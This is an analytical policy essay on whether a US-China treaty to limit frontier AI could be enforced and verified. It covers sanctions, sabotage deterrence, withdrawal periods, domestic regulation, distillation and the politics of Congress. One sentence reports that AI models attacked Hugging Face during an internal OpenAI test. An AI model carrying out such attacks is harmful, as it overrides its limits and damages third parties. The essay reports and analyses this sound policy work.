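The trade limits put pressure on outsiders, but members could also break the rules. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline for ending production of the gases. The other members restricted its exports of them and tied international funding to its progress, and Russia closed its factories about five years late. Another breach came to light only in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and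 emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Scientists detected this breach because the gas accumulates in the air, where anyone can measure it. Secret AI training leaves no such trace.

The limits on selling AI chips to outsiders in Scher and colleagues' draft would work similarly. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also let outsiders buy other advanced chips only with permission and tracking. It defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which would include chips for many phones and cars. Staying out would therefore harm most countries, though it would do less harm to one that could make its own chips.

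### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return the council lifted its sanctions. Any of the other governments in the deal could report a serious breach to the council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it passed none, the sanctions came back. Under this mechanism, known as snapback, a single permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them.

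For about three years the deal worked as intended. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Then Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Snapback applied only to Iran, so it did nothing to keep the United States in the deal. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most Security Council members replied that the United States had lost the right to do so by leaving.

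By June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. Only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned in late September.

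Russia and China refused to recognise the restored UN sanctions on Iran. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, so its refusal removed much of the pressure. Iran also abandoned a recent agreement to readmit inspectors, who could no longer account for its enriched uranium. Snapback had produced a decision to restore the sanctions, but governments still had to enforce them.

An AI treaty could penalize either side by default. For example, chip sales to a country might stop 30 days after a formal complaint against it unless the main parties voted to continue them. But a government could then file a false complaint to hurt its rival, so the treaty would need a minimum standard of evidence and someone other than the accuser to judge whether the complaint met it.

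### Responses short of force

The quickest response would be to match the breach. International law lets a state suspend a two-party treaty after a serious violation by the other side. American companies would still have their chips and could restart banned training within days. The threat is believable if governments mainly fear falling behind. If they signed because they thought the training itself could end in catastrophe, matching the breach would add to the danger, and a party considering cheating might doubt they would do it. Governments could limit the response to one supervised training run of similar size, much as the sugar refiners matched one another's violations without ending their cartel.

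Cutting off chips would work more slowly, because the offender would keep the ones it had. If its stock would otherwise have doubled over the next year, a complete cut-off would leave it at the end of that year with half the chips it expected, but as many as it had when it cheated. The United States and its allies could apply pressure through their control of most of the supply of advanced chips, and China could do so by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025. Chips that needed regular permission from both governments to keep running would allow a much faster cut-off, but each government would fear that the other might disable its data centres in a crisis.

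Broader trade sanctions could do more economic damage, though they would also hurt the countries imposing them. The United States and China already use tariffs and export controls against each other in disputes unrelated to AI. Because either country may face these penalties even if it keeps an AI treaty, the threat of them is a weak reason to comply.

Countries could also withdraw shared benefits, such as access to each other's models or to new medicines developed with AI. In the RAND study's terms, sharing benefits raises B, the payoff for coming second, and a party that cheated would risk losing those benefits. The benefits would have to arrive continuously for this to work, because a company can end online access to a model in minutes but can't take back model weights after handing them over.

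These penalties would do little to deter a government that expected a decisive win within months, because it would not expect to need its partners for long.

### The threat of sabotage

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally have to try sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans first, but could skip these in an emergency. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

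The draft lets one country decide alone to use force, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards, whereas an inspection needs the council's consent in advance. The United States could therefore bomb a Chinese data centre under the treaty more easily than it could inspect one. It could also block any later finding that the attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

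Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that any state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert hacking, move on to attacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the great powers. They also recommended building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

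Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, think the threat could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but here a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about what its rival was about to achieve. Jason Ross Arnold wrote in AI Frontiers that the warning signs are hard to observe, so a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one.

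Suppose a government believes that a strike on its rival's superintelligence project has a 10% chance of starting a major war, and that such a war would be as bad as letting the rival control a superintelligence. If the strike is certain to stop the project, it will seem worthwhile once the project's chance of success rises above 10%. If the strike has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 20%. These thresholds are low given that the evidence may be wrong, and they would be lower for a government that feared superintelligence more. In the earlier example of false alarms, a flagged data centre had about a 9% chance of breaking the rules.

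Supporters of deterrence reply that governments would consider sabotage with or without a treaty. Scher and colleagues include sabotage in their draft partly so that every country knows in advance what would provoke it and how an attack should end. Inspections could also reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by letting a wrongly suspected government show it was innocent, provided it could admit inspectors before its rival decided to attack.

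### How much can change during a notice period?

Most arms control treaties let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. Scher and colleagues propose twelve, during which the departing state would have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

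They concede that these conditions go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. A country that wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips before withdrawing. Its refusal would at least give the other parties early warning, but the conditions might also deter a government from signing, since it could never leave in practice.

AI could change a lot while the parties waited. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months.

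| Step | Time allowed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a suspicion, in Scher and colleagues' draft | 5 days | 1.03-fold |
| Settling a dispute over access to a site, in the Iran deal | 24 days | 1.15-fold |
| Restoring UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days | 1.2-fold |
| Leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | 1.7-fold |
| Leaving the INF Treaty | 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| Leaving under Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | 8-fold |

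Six months covers one and a half doublings, or nearly threefold growth (2¹·⁵ ≈ 2.8). If models could do a day's work when a country gave notice, they could do almost three days' work by the time the country left.

The measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that this length had recently been doubling about every four months. The result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. Six months would bring about fourfold growth at the 89-day doubling time METR reported in January 2026, but 1.8-fold growth at the roughly seven-month doubling time typical of 2019 to 2025.

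METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models have already reached that level. Succeeding half the time on well-defined tasks also doesn't show that a model can work reliably on its own, or that it is three times as dangerous. The trend comes from companies that compete openly and use ever more chips, so it would overstate the progress of a country that obeyed the treaty until it left, and perhaps that of a small secret project.

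### Governments as the enforcers at home

A company, rather than a government, might commit the first breach. If its government found the illegal training run and stopped it the same day, other countries could treat the run as a crime rather than a broken treaty. To do this, the government would need a regulator with the legal power to stop a training run.

The US government has used export controls as a substitute for such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A foreign government would also find it hard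 to rely on a restriction that the White House can lift after private talks.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a permanent law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. It would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They would have to assess the risks when they started training a frontier model, when they started using one internally, and before they released one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The regulator could then block a model's training, internal use or release.

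Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to see how well companies protect their model weights, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Amodei prefers to pace development with thresholds based on a model's abilities rather than a cap on computation. He did not suggest any numbers for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. A company could pass one only if its safety and security had improved enough.

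The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a more specific framework that Anthropic published earlier in the year. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A smaller company could therefore train a very large model without being covered. The computation threshold is also ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a government that signed it would need a much stricter law. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would come closer, because it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

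### The 60 to 90 day wait

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five principles. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter, voluntary version.

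If such models came out every three months, a 90-day wait would mean that developers always did capability research with the previous generation. At most about four models a year could each help build the next, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast the machines worked.

The wait would not limit how much each model improved on the last. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks that the wait is too short and that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement. The same research can make a model both safer and more capable, which would also be a problem for the regulator, as it is for embedded evaluators with the 14-day rule.

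### Who would supervise the regulator?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that case-by-case approval of AI models could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams).

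In aviation, which Anthropic offers as a model, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data set off software that pushed their noses down. AI companies employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, so an AI regulator would face similar pressure to rely on them.

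The companies also have a commercial interest in the rules. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of their safety concerns are genuine but points out that cheaper rivals threaten their position. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI supports many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in extreme cases. Amodei has since promised to make lobbying for his principles one of his top priorities, and people will be able to check that promise against the bills Anthropic supports.

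Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his view that such rules would let established companies write the law and keep newcomers out. Exempting small companies partly answers this complaint, but a successful newcomer would eventually need approval from a regulator its older rivals had helped shape.

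Amodei's proposal includes some safeguards against a weak regulator. He would let states pass stricter laws, and wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had complied with the law, so people could still sue a company after the regulator had approved its model. thezvi supports both ideas, but expects that companies could game the required risk reports and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

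Lawsuits and state laws are less help against a regulator that is too strict or that punishes the president's opponents. A company facing such a regulator would need a quick appeal to a court, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons. Congress would also have to pass the law first. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 from outside the party, and 290 in the House.

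Regulatory capture would also be a problem for other countries. If an American regulator kept approving training runs that came close to the treaty's limit, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the regulator was weak, friendly to the industry, or helping its government cheat. They would have more reason to rely on the regulator if international inspectors could read its decisions and the test results behind them.

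## Would the United States and China accept a binding treaty, and is one needed?

Neither government has publicly offered to limit how powerful its AI may become. Donald Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, and China's foreign ministry reported that he called for cooperation on AI. Trump therefore accepts talks but rejects the kind of global rules a treaty might contain.

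US officials describe AI as a contest their country is winning. "We're an AI superpower. China is second," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. The two countries have since started a dialogue, but it covers incidents and testing methods, not limits on AI.

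Xi Jinping sounds much more willing to accept international rules. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China launched an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. He often says that AI must remain under human control. But The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* points out that he did not agree to slow AI development when he visited Washington in September. His foreign ministry had dismissed Dario Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering.

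Jake Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see American limits as a trap fits a story in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Mark Beall, who favours a deal, reminded a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for Moscow. Americans have a similar worry about China. According to the Los Angeles Times, China has a record of claiming to be behind in order to win concessions, and Washington came to think that its trade and cybersecurity deals with Beijing had put American companies at a disadvantage.

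The two governments may want different things from AI. Scott Kennedy, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Chinese see several races and care most about using AI in factories, robots and the rest of the economy. If so, Beijing would lose little by signing a ban on superintelligence, and its signature would be weak evidence that it would accept a limit that harmed its interests. Some Americans suspect that the focus on applications hides a programme to build more general AI.

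### Neither side wants to freeze the gap

A treaty that froze AI development in both countries at current levels would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never agree to this. A treaty that let China catch up first would require the United States to give up its lead, which, according to VOA, Trump has made clear he does not want to share.

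A hypothetical example shows when a compromise is possible. Suppose American officials expect that without a treaty they will be 12 months ahead in two years, while Chinese officials expect to be only three months behind. Suppose also that each government would accept a position three months worse than it expects in order to make a catastrophe less likely. The Americans would then sign only if the treaty left them at least nine months ahead, and the Chinese only if it left them at most six months behind, so no treaty could satisfy both. If each government would give up five months instead, they could agree on an American lead of seven or eight months.

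For a deal to be possible, the amounts the two sides would sacrifice for safety must add up to at least the difference between their forecasts, which is nine months here. A deal becomes easier if the two sides fear AI more or if evidence brings their forecasts closer together.

The evidence currently supports both forecasts. Chris McGuire, a former US official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July surprised many people in Washington, who had thought the gap was wider (Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*). An American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind US models in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States.

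Other signs suggest that the American lead is growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could grow to nine months. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, thinks it may already be widening because American companies keep their best models private (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). Zhipu's next flagship model is late, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

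The prospects for a treaty depend heavily on whether Chinese chips can replace American ones. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's processors can sustain long training runs (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). If they can, Chinese officials will have more reason to keep racing. If they clearly can't, the two forecasts should converge, and a deal that neither side would accept today might become possible.

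### Could pressure produce a deal?

Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. They had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response to Chinese progress, so they mean the threat as a route to cooperation.

Six weeks after the proposal was published, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that could serve this purpose. The November rule requires certain data centres outside the United States to get a licence before they supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. The United States could grant licences while talks went well and refuse them when talks stalled. The administration does not appear to have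 offered China such a trade.

In the example above, suppose the threat made Chinese officials expect to be nine months behind instead of three. They would then accept a treaty that left them up to 12 months behind, and the two sides could agree on any American lead between nine and 12 months. But American officials would learn of the threat too. If they came to expect an 18-month lead, they would demand at least 15 months, and the sides would be as far apart as before. Pressure helps only if it changes Chinese expectations more than American ones, or if American leaders will give up part of the advantage it gains them. It also makes the eventual deal more lopsided, and Fearon finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce.

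The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that a deal requires "mutual self-interest", not mutual trust. That is true of most arms control, but even enemies making a deal need some confidence that the other will keep its word. For example, a state will give in to a threat only if it expects that doing so will end the threat.

Chinese officials have reasons to doubt that the United States would lift its chip controls in exchange for a joint slowdown. It imposed them years before anyone in government proposed one. Amodei, the best-known American supporter of pacing, wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. Congress may also make the controls harder to lift. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress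 will add export controls to the annual defence bill. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's bargaining position, but a president can't trade away a control that Congress has written into law unless the law includes a waiver.

China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing now has stronger ways to do so, such as limits on rare earth exports, and that America's AI boom relies on Chinese parts for data centres. When Washington threatened to penalise Chinese AI firms in July, Beijing promised "all necessary measures" (Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*). In 2025, Chinese retaliation made Trump back down from his trade war, according to GZERO Media. That episode ended in a truce, so pressure from both sides can lead to a bargain. But the two sides agreed to stop hurting each other, and neither had to let inspectors in to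 confirm that it had stopped.

Pressure could do the most damage to inspections. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that a state will refuse inspections if it fears how the inspecting state might use what it learns. If Chinese companies were losing their chips to American policy, the Chinese government would have good reason to think that Washington would use a list of its data centres to find the next target. Goldstein and Salib's approach therefore seems more suited to getting China to negotiate than to making a treaty work afterwards. The approach would be more credible if Washington published in advance which restrictions it would lift, and when.

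### Could the United States slow down alone?

If American companies could slow down without losing their lead, the United States would not need China's agreement to do it. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that this is more feasible than most people think, because Chinese developers progress quickly partly by following American ones and so would slow down too.

ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. A follower can also buy training data a few months after the leader did for much less money, copy methods the leader has shown to work, or steal secrets.

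Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, judging by public release dates. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how far behind they would be without distillation. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. From experiments with distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and other limited evidence, the institute then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

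A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. The table applies the same relationship to cases where American companies give up part of their compute and Chinese companies keep all of theirs. One of the last two columns assumes that drafting always recovers half of the gap, and the other assumes that it always recovers six and a half months.

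| Compute given up | American advantage left | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

American companies would thus lose between a quarter and a half of their lead if they gave up half of their compute. This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Deeper cuts are riskier, and nobody knows which of the last two columns is more accurate.

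American companies could also keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from six months later, so the gap might stay the same or widen. The delay would also give outsiders more time for safety tests. But ChinaTalk does not count waiting to release models as pacing, because the companies' internal models would keep improving, and the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test inside OpenAI.

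These numbers are uncertain. Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this. The estimate of what distillation contributes rests on little evidence, and Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation.

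Chinese developers may also be getting less help from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, American restraint will do less to slow China, because Chinese developers will already have lost much of that help. But the American lead should grow towards 13 months, leaving more time for safety work. The safeguards are weakest for coding agents, because customers can see every action an agent takes even when its reasoning is hidden. Coding is also the skill that matters most for hacking and for building better AI.

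### Does restraint hand over the lead?

Many people in American politics and business reject any plan that risks the country's lead in AI. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. On this view, a Chinese victory would be more dangerous than the technology itself, so making AI safer does not justify even a small chance of losing the lead.

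The argument is strongest if AI systems begin to improve one another quickly. The average gap of seven months comes from years of fairly steady progress. If a few months of automated research could bring a decisive advantage, the side that paused just before that point might never recover. A follower that had stolen the leader's model would also not need years of its own work, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. A unilateral slowdown would therefore require much better security.

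A slowdown would also cost American companies money. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, has fallen from around 70% to about 30% in a year. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose money, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

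If the United States slowed down alone, it would also give away something it could have traded, since China would get American restraint without promising anything in return. Congress could partly avoid this by passing limits that lapse after a year unless China adopts similar ones, though a short deadline might encourage China to wait to see whether the Americans lost patience.

Whether a slowdown needs a treaty depends largely on how long it would last. A lead of six to nine months leaves time for safety tests, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, but not for a halt of several years, such as the one that Scher and colleagues propose. Most people who want a pause want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international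 pause, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign.

### What the new Congress can do

Even with 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, the Democrats will need votes from others for each step in the table. The table assumes that every member votes.

| Step | Senate votes | House votes | Votes needed from outside the party | Role of the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | 60 to end debate | 218 | 4 senators | Signs or vetoes it |
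| Override a veto | 67 | 290 | 11 senators and up to 40 representatives | None |
| Approve a treaty | 67 | None | 11 senators | Negotiates it and completes ratification |

Approving a treaty takes the same two-thirds vote in the Senate as overriding a veto, but Congress can't force a treaty on an unwilling president as it can a law, because only the president can negotiate a treaty and bring it into effect. Even a Senate that unanimously wanted a treaty with China would have to persuade Trump or wait for his successor, who takes office in January 2029.

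Trump's support could make ratification much easier, since Republican senators who would never help Democrats override his veto might vote for a treaty he had negotiated. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties. The Communist Party controls the committee, so ratification depends mainly on whether Xi wants a treaty.

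The most ambitious bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced models before deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

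The bill also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, and in November it was still in committee (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Sanders plans to revive it in January, when the new Congress meets. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass under the Republicans. The new Congress will be more receptive, but a permanent ban goes much further than the limits AI companies have proposed, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

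If an American ban did pass, it would be the kind of costly signal Kydd describes, because a government planning to win the race would be unlikely to threaten its own engineers with prison. Chinese officials would still have to consider that a later Congress could repeal it.

Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, according to polling cited by Wiblin, who campaigns for stronger AI safety laws. The polling doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over AI, or would accept the same rules if China refused them. Wiblin doubts that two-thirds of Congress would support strong limits today.

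He therefore suggests steps that could survive a veto or avoid one. Both parties might support a law requiring companies to protect their model weights before training stronger models. Congress could attach money for the government's AI testing centre to a bill that the president can't easily refuse, such as the defence budget. Congress could also make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Their testimony would give Chinese officials public evidence about American projects that they would otherwise have to get from spies.

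### What middle powers could do

Middle powers can't stop the AI race between the United States and China by signing a treaty with each other. In 1997 Canada led a group of states that banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, China or Russia, and many of the states that joined destroyed mines they owned. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer parallel for AI, because no state that has the weapons has joined. Apart from France, where Mistral is based, few middle powers have a developer near the frontier, so they would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a ban among themselves.

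Other countries have some influence over the United States and China because Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make chipmaking machines, processors and memory that both need. Their governments could in theory refuse to supply either country until both accepted limits. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Dutch chipmaking machines contain American technology that Washington can control. More realistically, these governments could require suppliers to record where each chip goes, which a later treaty would need anyway.

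Some of them also host the computers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has been trying harder to rent computing power in Europe. European governments could require data centres to identify any customer, Chinese or American, who rents enough chips for a very large training run. The November rule gives the United States some control over such rentals, but a European register that applied equally to both countries' companies would seem less hostile to Beijing.

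Britain's advantage is its AI Security Institute, whose tests the American and Chinese governments might both find useful. But its joint assessment of K3 with the United States may make it look partisan in China. Countries that belong to both Western and Chinese-led bodies could be better hosts for talks or for a neutral data centre where inspectors test encrypted records. Middle powers that want the G20 to adopt the Manchester Compact could start by putting its reporting duties into their own laws.

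### Preparing for a moment that may come suddenly

Outside analysts expect little agreement soon. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, correctly predicted that the September summit would produce little. McGuire thinks its limited results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, sees room only for narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested to VOA that the two governments start by explaining how each sees those risks and what it can do about them at home.

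Views could change quickly after a serious accident. Wiblin expects that the days and weeks afterward could be the most important in AI policy, and that angry legislators would want something as simple as a ban on superintelligence. People who had already worked out how to define such a ban and check compliance would strongly influence it. Without them, governments might sign a ban that nobody could verify.

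Verification research has the longest lead time because the better tools will take years to develop. Starting now would cost very little compared with AI chips and wouldn't commit anyone to a treaty. Britain and France, for example, could let each other's inspectors try to account for every hour of chip time on a publicly owned supercomputer, which would have few commercial secrets to protect. American and Chinese engineers could separately try to break the same sealed monitoring device and publish what they found. Each government would then know how reliable the device was before having to decide whether to trust the other side.
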